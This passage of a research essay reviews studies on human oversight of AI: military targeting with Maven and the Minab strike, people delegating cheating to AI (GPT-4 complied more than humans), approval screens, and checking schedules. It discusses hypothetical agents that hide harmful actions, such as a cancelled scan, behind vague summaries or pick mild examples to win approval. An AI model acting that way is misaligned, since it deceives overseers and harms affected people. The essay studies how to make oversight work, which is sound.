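Participants also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than the farmer who profited from the war. When the researchers repeated the study in 2020, 49% supported bombing the unidentified person. A later group of 93 Americans estimated, on average, a 58% chance that he belonged to ISIS.

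That assumption explains only a small part of the effect. Suppose support rises evenly from 24% when the person is certainly a civilian to 78% when he is certainly a soldier. A 50% chance that he is a soldier would then give 51% support, and a 58% chance would give 55%. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty itself, because a person who might be an enemy gets much less protection than a known civilian.

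In the second study, participants saw the odds that the bystander was in ISIS. When the odds were even, 40% supported bombing, though only about 25 people saw that version. Danielson and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased guess, but this is debatable. The probability that a man is a member, given that an ISIS operative has just entered the house he is in, could be above 50% or far below it. The studies show that people assume an identity for the bystander when none is given, but they don't show that this assumption is wrong.

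The third study found no significant difference between the conflict with ISIS and one between two invented countries, so hostility to ISIS doesn't seem to be the cause. Attitudes to war matter more. In the fourth study, people who thought anything is fair in war were more willing to bomb, whether the bystander was innocent or guilty.

The fifth study, with 297 people in the UK, limits how far the finding extends. Only 32.5% supported bombing the unidentified person, not significantly more than supported bombing the innocent farmer. Participants put the chance that the unidentified person was in ISIS at 52%. They still rated him as more deserving of death than anyone except the known soldier.

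In these studies, participants read that nothing was known about the bystander, so showing "identity unknown" on a target display may itself influence reviewers, at least American ones. Leaving the field out could be worse, because reviewers might not realise that anything is missing, but the studies didn't test that. The participants were members of the public judging a pilot's choice, not officers approving a strike.

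### AI-generated target lists

Armies use AI to help select targets, but as of late 2026 very little is known about how carefully people check the results. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US military's Maven Smart System combined radar, satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the best-placed unit to strike each target and generated plans of attack.

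Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that the chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven to strike 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. It also cites reports that the US selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could process before Maven.

The number of targets in a day doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each one. A thousand a day averages one every 86 seconds, but if 100 teams shared the work around the clock, each could spend 2.4 hours on a target. Planners could also have examined many of the sites long before the war. To know how much checking took place, we would need the number of reviewers and the time they spent on each target.

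In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officer's account is evidence that some reviews were perfunctory, but it can't show how long most reviews took or how many wrong targets the reviewers approved.

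Responsible Statecraft published a warning that people approving Israel's targets could be "simply rubber stamping" them, and a call for Israel to explain what its human review consists of. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. The argument concerns responsibility and does not measure approvals, but it identifies a way to mislead reviewers that is the opposite of showing them only a total on a dashboard. Someone who sees targets one at a time could find each strike acceptable and never consider the total destruction.

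### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a type of missile whose controls Cummings had studied. The Pentagon hadn't published its inquiry by late October, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

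The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound, and the US target database still listed it as military. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a Bloomberg report that satellite images had for years shown separating walls and a playground. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

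Accounts differ on whether anyone involved in the strike had a warning. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the computer systems weren't connected. According to Just Security, the most recent reporting indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If the first account is right, the screen lacked the crucial fact, and reviewers may have made an error of omission by not looking for themselves. Better information on the screen might not have helped if commanders were bypassing warnings.

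The role of AI is also disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. But in March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military leaders who said the military would have selected such a compound in advance and mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true if Maven recommended a site that people had wrongly classified years earlier. The recommendation would then have looked like a second opinion but been based on the same mistake, much like the clinic agent's label "stale".

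### Could the same tools protect civilians?

Defenders of these systems argue that people miss things too, and that software can give the person deciding more information. Minab partly supports this argument, because a program that compared recent satellite images with the target database might have detected the playground. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

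Deference isn't harmful if the advice is better than the reviewer's own judgement. In an early test that Just Security describes, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. An analyst who always deferred to that version would have dropped from 84% to 60% accuracy. Deferring to a system that was right 95% of the time would have improved the analyst's results. But recognising tanks is different from recognising civilians, and an old test is weak evidence of how the current software performs.

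Evidence from actual strikes is scarce. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The US keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so it is hard to tell whether they caused any change in casualties.

Shabibi also describes a case in which extra information apparently led to deaths. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle but couldn't identify the people inside, and the commander mistook them for enemies.

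In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) supports dashboards that reveal part of an AI system's process, but warns that they complicate its use and can compromise human control. Witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most of the Senate bills that Just Security reviewed require some form of human control, but they don't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs.

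Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths if the software increases the number of strikes. A system that halved the rate of mistaken targets while producing ten times as many targets would lead to five times as many mistaken strikes. It would still meet the requirement in the AI Guardrails Act, one of the Senate bills, that such systems make errors no more often than trained people do.

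## How vague instructions weaken the sense of responsibility

According to Cummings's idea of the moral buffer, people who act through software may feel that the software made the decision. A clinic manager could also approve a goal, suspect that an agent will do something shabby to reach it, and deliberately avoid asking.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) explains the appeal of vague instructions through the moral cost of cheating, the discomfort of seeing yourself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. Someone who orders a specific lie feels that discomfort, while someone who orders a result and leaves the method to a machine has plausible deniability, because they can profit from the lie and still say they never asked for it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview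 with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

### Reporting die rolls through a machine

Köbis and colleagues showed each participant ten die rolls and paid them according to the numbers they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Behaviour in this game predicts some real dishonesty, such as fare-dodging on public transport.

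The first study randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four ways of reporting. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others had to use a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- **Explicit rules:** they stated which number the machine should report for each face of the die.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from. One was honest, one exaggerated some rolls, and one consisted entirely of sixes.
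- **A goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study had 801 participants, and those in the machine groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. Its machine figures cover only the people who chose to delegate.

| How participants reported | Honest in both studies | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
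| Themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Dial | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating, whichever method they used, so the size of the reward doesn't explain these differences.

Vagueness can't explain the first drop, from 95% to 75%, which the researchers hadn't expected. People who wrote explicit rules had to specify the false number, just as people who lied in person did. Having a machine tell the lie may have made lying easier. Writing a rule for rolls in general may also be easier than misreporting a roll you have just seen.

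About half of the people delegated with each of the three methods, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so when the instructions could be vaguer. People apparently didn't seek out the dial as cover for cheating, but most who used it didn't choose the honest setting. This matters for oversight because reviewers rarely choose their own display.

The experiments show that the interface changed what people asked for, but they give less evidence about why. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Their explanation for the behaviour is plausible deniability, which the experiments didn't measure directly.

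### Did the dial invite people to cheat?

Participants could have taken "maximize profit" as an invitation. If researchers build a profit setting into a game, a reasonable person may assume they are allowed to use it.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results held. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the exact words or on the contrast with accuracy. But the new labels still presented profit as a legitimate setting, so the effect could still come from the interface inviting people to choose it.

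A follow-up led by Neele Engelmann, which Nils Köbis describes in the interview, changed the label more drastically. People misused a setting called "maximize cheating" less than one called "maximize profit", but explaining how the system worked didn't reduce misuse. The explanation should have helped if people had misunderstood the system, so they seem to have had a fair idea of what it would do and to have minded more when the label named it. However, the word "cheating" also signals that the researchers disapprove, so this result fits the invitation theory too.

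Another problem is that the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so people choosing at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Someone who didn't understand the dial and left it near the middle counted as a partial cheat.

Random choices can't explain the whole result, though. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, whereas random choice among the six dishonest positions would give one in six. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. The dial did increase cheating, but the fall from 95% to 15% probably exaggerates how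 many people set out to cheat.

### Instructions in ordinary language

People now usually instruct agents in words. In a third study, 390 people reported die rolls themselves and wrote separate instructions for a human agent and a chatbot. The participants said they had intended 25% of the instructions to ask for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, largely because they saw more requests for partial cheating.

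Participants did not request significantly more cheating from the machine than from the human. This suggests that the form of the instruction matters more than whether a machine receives it, which complicates the idea that delegating to AI makes people behave less morally.

A fourth study found a small difference. Its 695 participants were asked to declare money they had earned, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

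Written instructions produced much less cheating than the dial, which is puzzling because anyone could have typed something just as vague, such as "earn me as much as you can". One possible reason is that the writer has to come up with the evasive phrase, which may feel almost as bad as asking for the lie, whereas with the dial, the vague option is already there. If so, reviewers are more like the people using the dial, because the agent has already written the proposal and they only have to click to approve it.

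Human agents also resisted more than machines did. According to the press release, they fully complied with 42% of requests for maximum cheating in the die-roll game, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents refused even though they could earn a bonus by following the instructions as intended. All the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. A manager who gives a human assistant a shady goal may face an awkward question or a refusal. If an AI agent complies instead, the reviewer may be the only person who could object.

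### Getting someone else to do it

People used intermediaries this way long before AI agents existed. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

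Choosing an agent can work as a vague instruction. In an additional study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose agents after seeing how each agent had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, a clinic that picks the billing agent that brings in the most money never has to tell it to mistreat anyone.

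Onlookers are also somewhat more lenient towards those who act through others. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge a company whose cancer drug went from $3 to $9 a pill. The company either raised the price itself or involved a smaller company that did so. In one experiment, 518 people each read one version of the story. In another, 43 people compared all four versions. Participants rated how unethical the original company's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very).

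| What the first company did | Read alone | Compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired a company to sell it at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

When people read only one version, they were more lenient even if the first company had planned the increase and kept control of it. When they compared the versions, they were more lenient only if it was unclear what the company had known or controlled. An approval screen usually shows one proposal by itself, the condition in which Paharia and colleagues found the most leniency.

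However, judging a company is different from deciding what to do yourself, and only one of these experiments asked about people's own behaviour. Participants rated their likelihood of hiring an underpaid cleaner at 3.61 through a firm and 3.05 directly, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference just missed statistical significance and could be due to price, because the firm was 50 cents an hour cheaper.

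Milgram's experiments provide better evidence about people's own conduct. Paharia and colleagues note that his participants were even more likely to have the learner shocked when they could direct someone else to do it.

Onlookers may also be lenient towards people who act through AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a hacking scenario in which one party gave instructions and the other carried them out. When the human had a medium degree of agency, people put more blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI. A manager who leaves the details to an agent might therefore expect others to blame the agent.

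### What happens when overseers have only one option

An overseer can also feel less responsible without wanting an excuse. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and the screen listed six possible responses. An AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants then had seven seconds to choose a response or reject them all.

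The correct response was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every response led to a crash, so that each participant would experience at least one. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one option felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt less involved in causing the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so even a little choice seems to preserve the feeling of responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding pseudo-choices that give the overseer no real control.

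Groups that felt less responsible didn't clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility were similar too, but the results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

A screen with one option works much like a permission prompt, since the overseer can only accept or reject the proposal. People shown this screen rejected about 3% of the proposals and decided faster than the others. But they had little reason to reject anything, because the proposal was right in nine rounds out of ten and rejecting it couldn't rescue the drone.

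People with one option may also have been right to feel less responsible, because their only crash was usually the unavoidable one at the end. The other groups made more mistakes in the first nine rounds, so when they answered the question about "the crash", they may have been thinking of crashes they had caused. The experiment didn't test whether people who feel less responsible approve more harmful actions.

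Working with AI might make people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) asked people to imagine approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague, then learning that an audit had blamed their team for discriminatory lending. The hypothesis was that those paired with the AI would take more of the responsibility. That would make sense if people find it easier to share blame with a colleague than with software.

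### When approving a proposal is like giving an order

Unlike a reviewer, who judges an agent's proposal and often gains little from it, the people in the die-roll studies gave the instructions and kept the profits. The manager who unknowingly approves the cancellation of Ruth Keller's scan has no knowledge of it to deny. A permission prompt that shows the exact action also makes it hard for someone who reads and understands it to deny knowing what they approved.

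The two situations coincide when an agent proposes a goal that benefits the reviewer, and the reviewer suspects how the agent might achieve it. Suppose the clinic's agent asks for approval to "increase revenue from late fees", and the manager's bonus depends on revenue. The agent could chase fees that patients properly owe, but it could also quietly make payment deadlines earlier or charge people whose bills went to an old address. A manager who approves the proposal without asking which it will do is in much the same position as someone turning the dial towards profit.

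Businesses already buy software that is sold on a vague goal. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department has sued its maker over alleged price-fixing. A landlord could use such a program without ever asking for anything illegal.

It is hard to prove afterwards what somebody meant. Rahwan points out that a log may record the instruction "maximize my profit" but not whether the user intended it innocently. Similarly, a record that the manager approved "increase revenue from late fees" would look the same whether the manager expected polite reminders or unfair charges.

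If managers approve the vague proposal but refuse one that mentions the earlier deadlines, they may have learned something new or lost the excuse of not knowing, and we can't tell which from the number of approvals. Users often reject plans, but that doesn't settle the question, because a developer rejecting a plan usually has no reason to want its methods kept vague.

An experiment could distinguish ignorance from deniability by asking reviewers what they expect the agent to do, then showing them either the goal alone or the goal with the method. Deniability would be the better explanation if reviewers who already expected the unfair method approved the vague proposal but refused the explicit one. Paying only some reviewers a share of the revenue would show whether personal gain matters. Asking the question first could affect the result, because people who have written down what they expect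 can no longer claim ignorance. Some reviewers would therefore need to answer after deciding, or a separate group could answer instead. Köbis and colleagues used a separate group to check what people expected from each set of training data.

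## Displays that show consequences, and what they cost

If the clinic's screen stated that "increase revenue from late fees" meant bringing payment deadlines forward, the manager could not overlook the method or later claim not to have known about it. Designers have tried showing possible harms on the screen and changing when or how often the agent asks for approval. These changes address different causes of permissiveness, and most tests of them did not measure whether reviewers approve harmful actions.

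### Photos in a permission request

Hossain and colleagues' approval screen adds a sentence explaining how an action is connected to earlier events. A phone can go further and show users what they could lose. Harbach's *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures* (2014) describes a redesign of Android's old list of app permissions, which few users understood. When an app asked for access to storage, the new screen showed the user's own photos, changing every 1.5 seconds, and warned that the app could delete them. For other permissions, it showed three names from the user's phone book or the user's location on a satellite map.

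The examples supply a missing fact and make the loss feel closer. The phone picks them at random, so each request also looks a little different, which might slow habituation.

Harbach and three colleagues tested the screen in a laboratory with 36 people using their own phones, and online with 332 people choosing apps for an imaginary friend called John, whose invented photos and contacts appeared on the screen. Participants made six choices. Each time they could install either of two apps that did the same job, one of which asked for more permissions, or install neither. Averaged over the six choices, the results were:

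| Choice | Laboratory, usual screen | Laboratory, personal examples | Online, usual screen | Online, personal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App asking for more permissions | 40% | 27% | 47% | 32% |
| App asking for fewer | 56% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Neither | 4% | 27% | 7% | 21% |

Fewer people installed the apps that asked for more permissions, but the apps that asked for fewer did not gain installs on average. Online, the share of people choosing the note-taking app with fewer permissions fell from 79% to 58%, while the share choosing its rival stayed at about 13%, which looks like general caution. People did distinguish between apps in other cases. The share choosing a game that asked for no permissions rose from 49% to 68%, and a weather app that asked for the phone's location lost little, apparently because the request made sense.

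These results don't show how often people approved unsafe apps, because the researchers counted permissions and didn't use apps known to be malicious. Someone who installed neither app might also have found a better one later.

Online, 33% of participants who saw the personal examples gave the highest rating for fear that John would lose private data, compared with 8% of those who saw the usual screen. Very frightened participants spent about five seconds longer on the permissions, whichever screen they saw. Fear may have made them read more carefully, but anxious people may do so anyway.

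The researchers also rewrote the descriptions and enlarged the headings, so the photos may not account for the whole effect. Participants saw the screen for the first time in the study, and nobody tested whether the effect would last through months of use. An earlier experiment by Serge Egelman gives some reason to doubt that it would. He showed people the profile details that a website would receive if they logged in with Facebook, and most ignored them out of habit. Harbach points out that those people had already disclosed the details to at least one online service. A clinic manager who reads patients' names all day may react to them more like Egelman's participants than like someone surprised by a private photo.

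### Taking part while the agent works

Another remedy involves the reviewer before the work is finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) describes Pista, an agent that pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause the user sees an explanation, the formula, and the cells it reads and fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, Pista shows it once instead of highlighting 500 changes. The user can ask a question, correct that step alone, or try an alternative and compare the two versions.

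This shows users facts that a final summary would leave out, before they can be swayed by a tidy result. It may also make users more responsible for the result, because they helped to make it.

Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, did one task with Pista and one with a plainer agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Several said Pista helped them catch problems they would otherwise have missed. One said they would never have thought to check a rule for colouring cells if the walkthrough hadn't stopped there. Participants also explained the agent's work in more depth after using Pista, and 12 felt more ownership of the result.

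The measured gains were smaller than these accounts suggest. Users and Pista together found an average of 2.12 issues per session, compared with 1.75 in sessions with the plainer agent. Participants met 53% of the task's requirements with Pista and 50% with the plainer agent. The two agents differed in what they explained and suggested, as well as in when they paused. To test whether taking part while the agent works matters, researchers would have to give a second group the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished.

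Trust still rose, and Sabouri and colleagues argue that people who check each step have better grounds for trusting the outcome. But the researchers didn't measure whether trust matched accuracy. One participant trusted Pista enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another went ahead because the steps matched what they had wanted to do. Similar reasoning led Magentic-UI's users to accept wrong answers.

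### Asking at better moments

An agent that pauses at every step again produces so many prompts that people stop reading them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the schedule of checks that takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents and noticed a regular pattern in which users check the result, search back for the first mistake, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while it redoes the rest. Checking late means a longer search and more work to redo, but each early check also takes time.

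Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

R(j) is the expected time still needed after step j if all later checks come at the best moments. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could occur. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. If every step succeeds with probability p, then P(no error) is p^(j − i), and P(first error at m) is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). The software works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total expected time.

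For example, suppose a task has two steps. A check takes 5 seconds, inspecting a step for the mistake takes another 5, and redoing a step takes 20. The comparison omits the time to explain a correction, because the user has to explain it no matter when the error is found. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, checking and correcting takes about 14 seconds on average with one check at the end, and 17 with a check after each step. If each step succeeds only 60% of the time, the averages are 60 and 50 seconds, so the extra check saves time.

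In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent's error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

These results concern wasted time, and a schedule that saves time can still prevent harm poorly. In the formula, redoing a mistaken cancellation might count as 20 seconds, although Ruth Keller would wait five months. The simulated agents were also so unreliable that only about a third of runs would finish without an error. The formula produces fewer checks as agents improve, even if the remaining errors are just as damaging.

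The model also assumes that a user who checks always recognises an error. Zhou and colleagues found in their preliminary study that participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. They suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the formula, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems, but they leave both changes to future work.

Some companies already reserve approval for such actions. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before "actions of consequence". Asking less often should reduce habituation, especially if an automated check handles the routine commands. However, fewer prompts didn't make people stricter in the study of user-written permission rules, so the remaining prompts also need better content. The software must also identify actions that nobody can undo, including those that look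 reversible in its own records, such as the cancellation of Keller's scan.

### What blurring does to a moderator's judgement

Showing harm more clearly can hurt the person who has to look at it. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and some see violent or sexual images all day. Blurring those images protects moderators by hiding detail, so it is also a useful way to test whether hiding harm changes people's judgement.

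Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked online workers to sort images into sexual, graphic, safe or other. Each worker saw nine images through one of six displays. Three of the displays strongly blurred the image at first and let workers reveal it with a slider, by clicking on small areas, or by hovering over them.

| Display | Accuracy compared with clear images, in percentage points | Would feel emotionally drained by the work |
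|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | +0.4 | 18% |

Accuracy with the three removable blurs didn't differ significantly from accuracy with clear images. Hovering to remove the blur significantly reduced workers' overall exhaustion score, but clicking seems to have tired them. Workers were predicting how the job would affect them after seeing only nine pictures, so the scores are weak evidence about the effects of months of moderation.

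Das and colleagues also asked workers whether they would approve each image for Facebook, which is closer to a reviewer's decision, but they didn't report the answers. Someone could correctly label a blurred picture as graphic and still be more willing to approve it than the unblurred version.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested grey and blurred images in a live review operation at Google. According to Das and colleagues, moderators felt better with grey images and still flagged the most extreme ones, but found blurring irritating. Later papers disagree about the effect on accuracy. Das and colleagues cite the Google study in support of their finding that fixed blur makes people less accurate, whereas *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on modifying hateful text for moderators, describes grey and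 blurred images as improving moderators' feelings without harming their performance. The Google moderators could see the original by pointing at the blurred image, so their blur wasn't really fixed.

Reviewers may be less likely to open the details behind a summary than to uncover a blurred picture, even though both displays shield them at first and keep the full content available. A moderator who has to classify a strongly blurred picture can see that it is incomplete and has every reason to look underneath, but "Clean up 40 stale appointments" looks complete, so a busy manager may never open the panel that mentions the scan.

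### Refusing too much, and choosing the victim

A vivid display can also make reviewers refuse actions they should approve. Clinicians became warier of discharging Mr Jones, for example, because of wording that contained no new information about him. A photograph of Keller might likewise lead a reviewer to keep her scan, to the detriment of patients who are waiting for the unused slots and would never appear on the screen.

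Warnings can exaggerate how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would feel. The Android screen truthfully told users that an app could delete their photos, but Harbach concedes that this is rather unlikely. He expects people to tire of extreme examples if the harm never happens. Browser users seem to have learned to ignore identity warnings for much the same reason.

Whoever chooses the example has a lot of influence over the decision. Harbach notes that a picture of the user's cat would probably stir less feeling than one of their child, and suggests that more private examples could strengthen the effect. A company that wants approvals would therefore do better to show the cat. Similarly, an agent that picks its own example could show the manager a patient who is only missing a blood-pressure check.

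Choosing at random prevents that kind of manipulation but often misses the person worst affected. If the clinic's screen named three of the 40 patients at random, Keller would appear 7.5% of the time. Always showing the worst case would include her, provided the software knew about the disconnected number, but might make the manager think all 40 patients were in her position. A fairer display would show the worst case and a typical one, the number of patients similar to each, and who would get the freed slots. The manager would have more to read, and nobody has tested whether such a display leads to better decisions.

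Showing personal details also reduces privacy. Harbach worried about people installing apps in public or on a shared tablet, where others could see the examples. The clinic's version would show Keller's medical care to whoever approves the agent's actions, who may have no other reason to know about it.

### What institutions ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. When the Act passed in 2024, these rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists.

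Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, people often deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes.

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, doubt that putting a person in the loop is enough. They argue that timely intervention also depends on knowing what the agent can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, and having real control over it. Controls such as a pause button are of little use to someone who can't tell when to use them, but companies tend to supply them first because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of the agent's work.

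Displays that show only results can hide a flawed method, as one of their cases shows. In a biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck the answer fell within the accepted range. A reviewer who saw only the result would have approved it, even though the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer next time.

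The laboratory also had a quick way to spot some errors. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher could glance at two lines on a graph and see whether the analysis was still tracking a walking fly. Passi and Singh want interfaces to offer task-specific cues like this instead of exhaustive logs. But the graph can look normal even when a mismatch between programming languages has shifted every label by one video frame.

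They also want organisations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, and to secure access to the agent's records after an incident. Otherwise, they warn, reviewers become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others built into the system. Their evidence comes from fieldwork and interviews, which can show why oversight fails but don't measure how much each of these conditions would lower the unsafe approval rate. Still, a manager with 200 requests to clear before lunch and no authority to hold the slot would gain little from even a perfect statement about Keller's scan.
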